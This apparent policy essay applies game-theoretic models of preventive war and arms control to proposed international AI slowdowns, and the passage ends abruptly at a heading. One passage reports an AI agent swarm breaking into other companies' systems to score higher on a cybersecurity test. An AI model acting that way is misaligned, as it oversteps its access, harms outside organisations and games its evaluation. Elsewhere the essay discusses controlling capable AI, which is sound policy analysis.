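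In these six decisions, the attackers chose programmes they could attack with consequences they could accept, rather than those closest to success, though six cases can't establish a general rule. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, a US Army monograph, recommended promising not to invade North Korea in exchange for substantial concessions on its weapons, and suggested that this might work better than threats.

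### When does waiting stop making sense?

Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) explains how progress and cost combine. In their model, state B must master two stages to build a bomb, and each year it has some chance of completing its current stage. State A monitors B but only sometimes learns how far it has got. Without a deal, B always continues, because a bomb would improve its bargaining position and A offers no reward for stopping.

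Whether A would attack a programme that it knows to be in the last stage depends on a comparison. Let p be A's chance of winning a war now and pₙ its chance once B has the bomb. War costs the two sides c_A and c_B a year, measured as shares of what they are arguing over. λ is the yearly chance that B finishes, and δ is the value today of 1 next year. Bas and Coe's condition for an attack can be written as:

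(δλ / (1 − δ)) × [(p − pₙ) − (c_A + c_B)] > 1 − p + c_A

The bracket is the power A would lose, minus the losses from fighting to keep it. The fraction in front grows as B gets closer to success. The right-hand side is the most A could gain this year by waiting.

Suppose that p = 0.8, pₙ = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, and that each side loses 0.05 by going to war. A then attacks if B's yearly chance of success is above about 13 per cent. If each side loses only 0.025, A attacks at anything above 8 per cent. If each side loses 0.1, the bracket is zero and A never attacks, however close B is to a bomb. As in Powell's account of preventive war, a short breakout time therefore invites attack only when a bomb would shift power by more than the losses from a war. Attacking Osirak risked only small losses, and attacking Iran had come to risk even smaller ones. War with North Korea looked ruinous, and Washington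 expected a Chinese bomb to shift power only a little.

A may also attack because it has heard nothing for too long. If B has a 30 per cent chance each year of passing the first stage and a 10 per cent chance of passing the second, then after five years without news or a nuclear test, A should think it 77 per cent likely that B is in the second stage. If the yearly chance of passing the second stage is 50 per cent instead, that likelihood falls to 38 per cent, because B would probably have finished by now if it had got that far.

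Better intelligence makes such mistaken wars rarer, but it can raise or lower B's chance of getting the bomb, depending on when A attacks. Suppose B has a 30 per cent chance each year of completing its current stage, and A's yearly chance of learning B's stage rises from 30 to 60 per cent. If A attacks only when it has proof that B has reached the second stage, B's chance of getting the bomb falls from 59 to 42 per cent. If A attacks after a single year without news, B's chance rises from 11 to 16 per cent, because A more often learns that B is still in the first stage and gives it another year. In this version of the model, every programme ends in either a bomb or a war, so making one less likely makes the other more likely.

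The historical record partly supports this. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) reports that preventive attacks followed in about 6 per cent of cases in which observers thought a bomb was less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent of the others. Governments were also more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when a bomb seemed that close. A programme that seems close to success is therefore in more danger, but about 94 per cent of those cases passed without an attack.

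### When a deal is possible

In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that two states can make a deal only if they would otherwise face a damaging conflict. They expect deals early in a programme or near its end, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous because B has more to give up. B may therefore refuse an early deal and keep building in the hope of a late one.

A fast programme makes a deal harder to sustain. On the earlier numbers, each side loses 0.05 in a war, so the most that A can offer B for stopping is the 0.1 a year that peace saves. If B cheats and succeeds, its bargaining position improves by 0.2, which is 0.1 more than the deal gives it. If A catches B first and attacks, B loses 0.1. The deal therefore holds only if A is at least as likely to catch B as B is to succeed. If the programme has a 20 per cent yearly chance of success, inspectors must detect an unfinished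 violation 25 per cent of the time. The required detection rate rises to 43 per cent when the chance of success is 30 per cent, and to 100 per cent when it is 50 per cent.

The agreements with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 fit the pattern of late deals under threat of war. China fits too, since Washington was unwilling to attack and so had little to offer in return for restraint and little means of enforcing it. But the model explains the end of the Iran agreement poorly. In the model, a deal breaks down when A catches B cheating, whereas the United States left more than a year before the IAEA verified that Iran had exceeded the limits. The attack of February 2026 also fits poorly. Evidence that a programme has made little progress should lead A to wait, and American intelligence had such evidence. The targets suggest that the attackers wanted to do more than delay Iran's nuclear programme.

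### From uranium to computing power

Negotiators of a coordinated slowdown in AI could borrow the method of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, first deciding how much time they would need to respond to a violation and then limiting capacity accordingly. The limits would apply to chips instead of centrifuges. Existing AI models would resemble partly enriched uranium, because a violator could start from them instead of from nothing. A developer that has found a better training method will still know it after its chips are gone, which closely parallels Iran's experience with centrifuges.

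Breakout time is harder to estimate for superintelligence than for a nuclear bomb. Physicists know roughly how much weapons-grade uranium a bomb needs, and inspectors can weigh what a country has. Nobody knows how much computing power it would take to create superintelligence, and each better algorithm lowers the amount. Two governments could agree on every chip in a rival's data centres and still differ by years about its breakout time. Since the decision to attack depends on how soon a government thinks its rival will succeed, the government with the shorter estimate could attack even if that estimate is wrong.

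Power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and weapons use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, so Iran's stocks at 60 per cent were a warning. Commercial and forbidden AI may run on the same chips, with no similar difference to serve as a warning. Iran would also have needed months to turn its material into a weapon. A dangerous AI system might also take months to become useful for gaining an advantage, or it might be usable as soon as training ends.

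The United States could bomb Iran without fear of nuclear retaliation, but neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without that fear. By Bas and Coe's reasoning, the damage such a war would do makes an attack less likely even when breakout time is short. It also makes the threat of attack harder to believe, so an AI agreement would need some other penalty to deter cheating.

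## What slowdowns have been proposed for AI, and how might they end?

Proposals for slowing AI range from a worldwide halt that could last decades to a few extra weeks between product launches. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to keep developing AI, but more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out three steps for companies and governments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that companies agree to wait longer between releases.

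| | What it stops | Who joins | How others check | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The US and China, then nearly every country | Monitored chips, inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers | Proof that superintelligence can be built safely, possibly after decades |
| Plan A | Rapid progress through automated AI research | The US and China, then other countries | Published research and audited chips | Superintelligence in 2040, or a collapse of the deal |
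| Amodei's three steps | Progress that outruns safety work | One company, then companies in democracies, then China if possible | Outside evaluators inside each company | No date; the pace depends on safety work |
| Release intervals | Frontier releases that follow too soon after the last | Leading companies, perhaps including Chinese ones | Public release dates | Companies shorten the gap if a rival defects |

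### A halt with no end date

MIRI's proposal limits the arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would cover some new models trained with less computation than models already in use. People could keep using existing models.

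Under MIRI's proposal, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The limit is this small so that a hidden cluster within it would take a long time to reach the banned level of training. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need two years, while 1,600 would need only a week. Reaching that level would not produce superintelligence, but MIRI set it low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous.

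Better algorithms would reduce that margin, so countries would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors can count chips, but they would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. The West learned the truth about the Soviet biological weapons programme in much the same way, after about 15 years.

Because the halt has no expiry date, there is no known final period when both sides would have the most reason to cheat. But it has to hold almost everywhere. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a deal without worldwide enforcement, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore impose sanctions and export controls on countries that refused to join, and disrupt their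 AI programmes if necessary.

### Slow development under Plan A

Plan A is a form of staged scaling. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments prevent AI from rapidly automating AI research. Capabilities still grow, but more through additional chips than better algorithms, because governments can guard chips more easily than ideas.

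Chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers, and both countries would join the audits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the chips built under it, an arrangement called mutual assured compute destruction.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models. This should let dozens of them catch up with the leaders, and it would make racing ahead less profitable because rivals could copy any advance. It would also help outsiders notice a dangerous method in a known laboratory sooner. But anyone with hidden chips could copy the same methods, which would shorten the breakout time of a secret project. One Plan A author guesses that covert projects could use about 38 per cent of all progress under full publication, and about 7 per cent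 if auditors worked in near-total isolation.

### Why not stop completely?

MIRI argues for a halt because, it says, nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make it reliably do what people want. Without that knowledge, regulators could not tell which further steps were safe.

The same Plan A author replies that time alone is a poor measure of a slowdown. Alignment might need the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed. A halt couldn't provide that much research, but large numbers of capable AI systems might. Lessons from today's models may also not apply to later designs. Developers with spare chips can use safer, less efficient methods. For instance, they could agree not to build models that reason in a form humans can't read, and use more compute to recover the lost performance.

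The choice depends largely on whether AI can be capable enough to help with alignment while still weak enough to control. If it can, ten years of AI-assisted research could be worth more than thirty years without AI's help. If it can't, each step of Plan A brings everyone closer to the danger. Either way, each step shortens breakout time because it leaves less for a violator to do.

MIRI wanted to halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, but that has become harder to do. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Plan A doesn't rule out a halt, and one co-author has written that a halt might be even better than Plan A.

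### How likely is a deal to fail?

One Plan A author estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that an international slowdown deal would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. Another estimates a chance of about 20 per cent that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the parties to act, but considers breakdown the bigger and more neglected risk. These are personal judgments, and there is no record of similar AI agreements to test them against.

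The history of arms limits makes 50 per cent look reasonable. The naval limits lasted about fifteen years and the nuclear test moratorium less than three. New START lasted longer, but its inspections stopped after ten years, which would count as serious degradation.

If a halt has a 50 per cent chance of ending within ten years, and the risk is the same every year, that risk is about 7 per cent a year. The halt would then have a one-in-eight chance of lasting 30 years, which is one reason the second author prefers Plan A to a halt. The yearly risk might fall as inspectors gained experience, or rise as better algorithms made cheating easier.

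The second author also estimates the chance of a "great future" at 95 per cent if Plan A runs for ten years as described, 50 per cent if governments only impose a crude limit on compute for ten years, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. If breakdown and covert projects are independent risks, Plan A has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding both. Even if every failure ended in disaster, the chance of a great future under Plan A would be 0.4 × 0.95, or 38 per cent, almost twice the estimate for no slowdown. Under the same assumptions, the crude limit would give a 20 per cent chance, equal to the estimate for no slowdown.

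That comparison favours Plan A partly because Plan A's author supplied the numbers, but it also shows that the outcome depends heavily on how the parties use the time. The author warns that a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run can be worse than none, because it may use up political support and a country's lead while leaving more compute for a later race.

A coordinated slowdown could easily start to break down over a dispute about what to allow. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

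*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, objects that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring and destroying chips but almost none for settling such disputes. Governments usually sign agreements to keep disputes from being decided by raw power, as with the World Trade Organization's system for settling trade complaints. They would hesitate to let a rival have the power to disable much of their economies without knowing what steps must come before that power is used. The reviewer suspects that the gap exists because any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing.

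One of Plan A's authors answered that muddling through case by case would still be a large improvement on the present, and invited better ideas. That is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to racing, but it does little to show that the deal would last. Staged scaling requires the parties to agree again at every step, whereas a halt requires fewer decisions because the ban stays in place if the United States and China can't agree to relax it. They would still have to agree to lower the training limit as algorithms improved, and a deadlock over that would help whoever wanted to push ahead.

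### Pacing without a treaty

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies should slow down without stopping. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He dismisses the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

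He changed his mind partly because, in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

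His first step is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic has committed to this on its own and has begun working with evaluators. Evaluators inside a company could greatly reduce detection time, but they don't give the company's rivals a way to respond. In the second step, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, the democracies' governments would seek a deal with China.

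In November Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei attributes the delay to higher standards for security and alignment, not to any incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

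The AI Futures Project expects the delay to achieve much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Both assessments can be right. Six weeks is a large part of Anthropic's lead over its rivals, but the rivals keep working, so progress at the frontier hardly slows. A company that delays alone can therefore lose much of its lead for a small gain in safety.

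Amodei's proposed waiting period would do more. It would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the wait would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones. The table gives the expected delays if developers apply the wait throughout the period of fast progress.

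| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants.

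Under the simpler release-interval scheme, companies would start with a minimum gap of, say, two weeks between their own frontier releases and add two weeks after each one, up to a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* puts the current interval at four to six weeks, so the minimum gap would not slow most companies until the third or fourth step. Anyone could check compliance from public launch dates. If one company defected, the others could shorten the gap again without restarting idle programmes.

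But launch dates reveal little about what a company is doing internally. A company could keep its promise on releases while using an unreleased model to build the next one, which would widen the gap between its private and public models. Plan A recommends limiting this gap. Release intervals give society more time to adapt to each model, but they do little to prevent a secret advance.

### The antitrust problem

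Antitrust law may prohibit American companies from agreeing to pause AI development together. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against their harms. But courts usually skip this step for agreements to limit output and simply condemn them, and a joint pause looks much like such an agreement.

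The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead considers a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and others pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, the legal risk is low, but no company has promised anything. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the scheme is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still stops another's work. A formal agreement carries the most risk.

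Features such as binding commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause hold, but they are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies that follow their lawyers' advice may therefore end up with a pause that lacks these features, which is the easiest kind to break.

A safety defence might fail too. The Supreme Court once rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it an assault on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks AI's catastrophic risks might persuade a court to be more lenient, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. Congress could largely remove the problem by requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

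Some critics oppose an exemption for companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's plan, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. German newspapers were similarly suspicious of Churchill's naval holiday. A leader may sincerely fear the technology and still gain from a limit that preserves the current order. This is a reason to let governments or independent bodies set the terms.

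### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The AI employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks for work on the technical and legal tools for a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. One signatory warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Governments have so far agreed on very little. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation.

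President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but did not explain what they would be. The Chinese government, in its account of the meeting, called for keeping AI under human control. The two governments have not yet agreed to a slowdown, and neither has published terms for one. If they do reach an agreement, a hotline could help prevent a false alarm from ending it.

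Chinese views on the specific proposals are harder to establish. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development. An academic summary from Fudan University describes the company's reasoning as pragmatic and emphasizes that laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and submit to verification. The summary is not a government position.

China's interest in a deal probably depends on whether it expects to fall behind. In *AI 2040*, China joins because the growing American lead is becoming frightening. The critical review of Plan A argues that China probably would not see things that way. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, while China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. One of Plan A's authors conceded that the argument weakens if China catches up, but added that the United States would then have more reason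 to want a deal.

Amodei's version offers China less. He wants to slow down without giving up America's lead, and to keep export controls on chips while negotiating. Chinese leaders could see that as an agreement to stay behind, much as Japanese naval officers saw the 10:6 ratio. The release-interval post argues that Chinese companies would lose little from a delay of a week or two each quarter, since they are already months behind. But if every company waits equally long, the Chinese companies will still be months behind.

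Lifland wants the United States to move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate either Plan A or a full halt. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, which limits how long such a pause could last before China caught up. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so a pause that short would mainly be useful for starting negotiations.

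## Is breaking an AI slowdown always the best move?

Lifland hopes an American pause would draw China into negotiations. Some critics think a rational Chinese government would instead use the time to pull ahead, and that a rational American government would do the same in China's place. If they are right, governments would break any slowdown they could, however much they feared superintelligence. Others argue that governments could keep to a slowdown because of this fear. The two sides disagree about how dangerous rushing is, how much the winner gains and how quickly a rival would notice cheating.

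### The case for always cheating

The strongest case for cheating, as critics made it in 2026, has four premises. The first is that superintelligence ends the contest. A loser can't punish a rival that has won for good, so the threat of retaliation can't sustain cooperation. The winner would not have to be all-powerful. At some level of capability, AI might improve itself so fast that rivals give up competing, and whoever reached that level first would win.

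The critics also hold that nobody can verify compliance in time. Superintelligence could be decisive as soon as it exists, and a government could build it in secret. Building a nuclear bomb, by contrast, doesn't win a war, and if a country used one, its rivals would know within minutes. Until the last step, work on superintelligence might look the same as permitted safety research, so inspectors might monitor a country for years without learning whether it was complying.

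The critics' third premise is that a government without reliable probabilities should minimise its maximum regret. For each option, it works out the most it could lose compared with the best choice in hindsight, then picks the option for which that loss is smallest. A government that paused while its rival won would have lost an enormous prize, and the critics think a government that broke the pause could never have as much to regret.

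Finally, the critics argue that uncertainty, which normally favours caution, favours cheating here. A government could pause safely only if it were almost sure that its rival was complying, and in their view it never could be. Each secret advance leaves less work to do, so the temptation to cheat grows. If both sides expect the pause to fail later, each has a reason to break it now. They add that the government most willing to break a pause is probably the one that cares least about safety.

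The first premise supports cheating less than it seems to. The repeated prisoner's dilemma showed that players can still cooperate in a game that is certain to end, if the victim of cheating has a good enough chance to respond before it does. The case for cheating therefore depends heavily on secrecy. It also depends on the cheater surviving after it wins.

### When restraint is the best reply

In a 2026 essay on restraining AI, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself, imagines a country that sees a 50 per cent chance of extinction if it alone rushes to build superintelligence. It puts the chance at 60 per cent if only its rival rushes, because it trusts its own safety work more, and at 10 per cent if neither does.

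Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but adding some shows when holding back is the better choice. Suppose a government values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, and one its rival leads at v. Suppose also that if neither side rushes, the resulting order is worth the average of those two orders, (1 + v)/2. Against a rival that holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, or 0.45(1 + v). Holding back is therefore better if v is above about 0.11. A government would want to cheat on a rival that kept its word only if it thought the rival's order was little better than extinction.

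The answer changes if the rival rushes. The table gives the value to one government when v = 0.5, assuming each is equally likely to finish first if both rush.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Government rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. The government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 46 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold is well below the near-certainty the critics demand, although it rises to 84 per cent when v is 0.2. It rises from 46 to 56 per cent if the rival is so reckless that its victory would carry a 90 per cent chance of extinction.

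Even the critics' rule about regret can favour holding back. When v is 0.5, a government loses 0.175 compared with the best choice if it rushes when its rival would have held back, but only 0.15 if it holds back while its rival rushes. With these risks, the rule favours rushing only if v is below about 0.46.

Other risks can reverse the result. If r is the chance of extinction when the government alone rushes, and s the chance when neither side does, holding back is the best reply to a restrained rival when:

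v > 2(1 − r)/(1 − s) − 1

| Risk if the government alone rushes (r) | Risk if neither rushes (s) | Restraint is better if v exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.67 |

Cheating becomes attractive if rushing is fairly safe or if slowing down achieves little. The critics doubt that a pause would do much good, because they expect researchers to keep disagreeing about whether AI had become safer. The last row is the most relevant for anyone who shares that doubt.

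Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which restraint is best whatever the rival does. Suppose each of two rushed programmes could fail in its own way, so that together they carry a 75 per cent risk. A government with v above about 0.45 would then hold back even while its rival rushed.

### The size of the prize

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the same dispute to a single inequality. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other will choose. One of them then develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The winner gets a payoff of A and the loser gets B. At equal pace, each has an even chance of winning, but a country that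 stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability, x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added danger.

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

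Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.2, so that the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and end up with 6 each, although they would have had 7 each if both had held back. If c is 3, neither wants to accelerate while the other holds back, but each must be more than 60 per cent sure (1.8 ÷ 3) that the other will hold back before it does the same. However large c is, it remains stable for both to accelerate, because in this model a second country that accelerates adds no further danger.

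Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on the winner's safety policy, and they find that a large enough danger can make both sides pause even without trust. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who will win, their formulas predict a race if the harm from losing control is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefit, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

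When one state is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other races. If the leader would win an equal contest 88 per cent of the time, and the winner takes everything, this happens whenever the cost lies between about 1.4 and 3.6. The laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes risks that the leader doesn't need to take.

A smaller prize for coming first therefore makes restraint easier in both models. As an alternative to a pause, the critics tentatively suggest joint development by American and Chinese firms, which would shrink that prize if both countries reached superintelligence together.

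### What rivals know about each other

Knowing more about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states with different research capabilities. Each chooses how much to spend on safety, and spending more slows it down. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety spending determines the chance of a disaster in which both states lose everything. If there is no disaster, the loser still gets something, but less if the two are bitter enemies.

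The model compares three conditions: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state is reluctant to cut safety when it can't tell whether doing so will help. With full knowledge, states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are level.

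Which effect dominates depends on how reliably a small lead wins. If the better performer always wins and both states have full knowledge, the leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 means a 90 per cent chance. When luck matters more, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the switch happens when a lead equal to a tenth of the performance lost to full safety gives a 65 per cent chance of winning.

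The atomic bomb illustrates how a race can become more decisive as scientists learn more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the range had narrowed and the United States was sharply increasing its spending. The war would have had much the same effect on its own, so the example is only suggestive. But if the route to superintelligence became equally clear, both a small lead and cheating on a slowdown would be worth more.

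This implies that inspectors monitoring a slowdown might show two governments that their AI programs are almost level, which would make a race more dangerous if the agreement failed. The model doesn't include an agreement or an option to stop, so we can't use it to judge whether the same inspectors would have kept the agreement from failing.

### When one government doubts the danger

RAND's model assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't think the danger is real may rush regardless, and may not even want a mutual slowdown.

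His example shows that one sceptical government can lead both to rush. Suppose one government thinks superintelligence carries no risk of extinction, while the other accepts Carlsmith's figures, and v is 0.5 for both. Against a restrained rival, the sceptic expects 1 from rushing and 0.75 from holding back, so it rushes. The worried government then has to rush as well, despite its fear of extinction, because it expects 0.35 from rushing and 0.20 from holding back.

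The worried government could offer the sceptic 70 per cent of the influence over the shared order instead of half. The deal would then be worth 0.85 to the sceptic, compared with 0.75 from an open race, and 0.585 to the worried government, compared with 0.35. Both gain by signing, but the sceptic could still get 1 by cheating successfully. If timely detection would return both sides to the race, the sceptic keeps its word only if the chance of timely detection is above 60 per cent.

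Two governments that both worry about the danger could rely on trust to maintain a slowdown, but a sceptical government needs a reason to fear getting caught breaking it. Persuading the sceptic that the danger is real would therefore bring it into negotiations and also reduce how much inspection the agreement needs.

Even a government that sees some danger can cause this problem. If it puts the risk of rushing alone at 20 per cent instead of 50, it cheats on a restrained rival unless v is above 0.78. The two sides could also agree at first and diverge later, as American and Chinese regulators do in the *AI 2040* scenario.

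### How mistrust can wreck a stag hunt

The heads of some leading AI companies say they would stop if the others did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

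*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes this exchange, shows how two firms with such preferences could still race to disaster. In the model, each firm advances until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. Each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. If this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin, and both outcomes are stable. If it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

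Faster detection doesn't always help in this model. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it may prefer to keep going until it knows. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is even faster.

Governments may also race because they wrongly think they are behind. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, the United States had built 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

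Carlsmith concludes that predictions of cheating can be self-fulfilling. If American officials keep saying that China will certainly break a deal, Chinese officials have reason to expect the United States to break it first, and they might then break it themselves even if they had intended to comply.

### How long cheating stays hidden

To test the critics' claim that a game-ending prize makes cooperation impossible, RAND uses a repeated version of its model. The two countries choose whether to accelerate in each round until AGI arrives, which ends the game. If one accelerates, both accelerate in every later round. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain restraint, especially if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime.

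If we ignore that interim income, restraint holds when the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds is less than c divided by the gain from accelerating. The side that cheats benefits only if AGI arrives before that response, but it faces the dangers of the race it started no matter when AGI arrives.

Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year and the gain is ten times c, which would make the one-off game a severe prisoner's dilemma. Restraint holds if the other side responds within five months, but not if it takes six. This probably overstates how stable restraint is, because in RAND's model accelerating changes who is likely to win without making AGI arrive sooner.

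*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second model by the same economists, shows how a high risk of disaster can sustain a slowdown even when detection is slow. Two firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety research. They can race, or pace themselves so that safety research keeps up. At low risk, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, pacing can be stable if each firm discovers the other's hidden progress soon enough. At high risk, pacing can be stable however long discovery takes.

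A firm has less reason to exploit a long delay if it is likely to destroy itself before it can benefit from its lead. For one set of profit and discount rates in the paper, with a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 per unit of time lets pacing survive a delay about seven times as long.

The critics' strongest argument is about secret research. Carlsmith accepts that the United States could hardly be confident that China had no hidden project to improve algorithms. But he guesses that a large coalition restricting compute could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He is much less optimistic about a pause lasting decades.

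## How long could an AI pause hold against a secret advance?

Carlsmith's figure of a few years is a guess. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model to work out how long two rivals would both gain from keeping a pause and paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In his main example, they would both gain for just under 19 months. The two countries' permitted AI models stay the same throughout, but a secret advance that would have taken 12 months at the start would take less than 7 by the end.

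Most of Gan's inputs are assumptions or come from another group's worked example, so his dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

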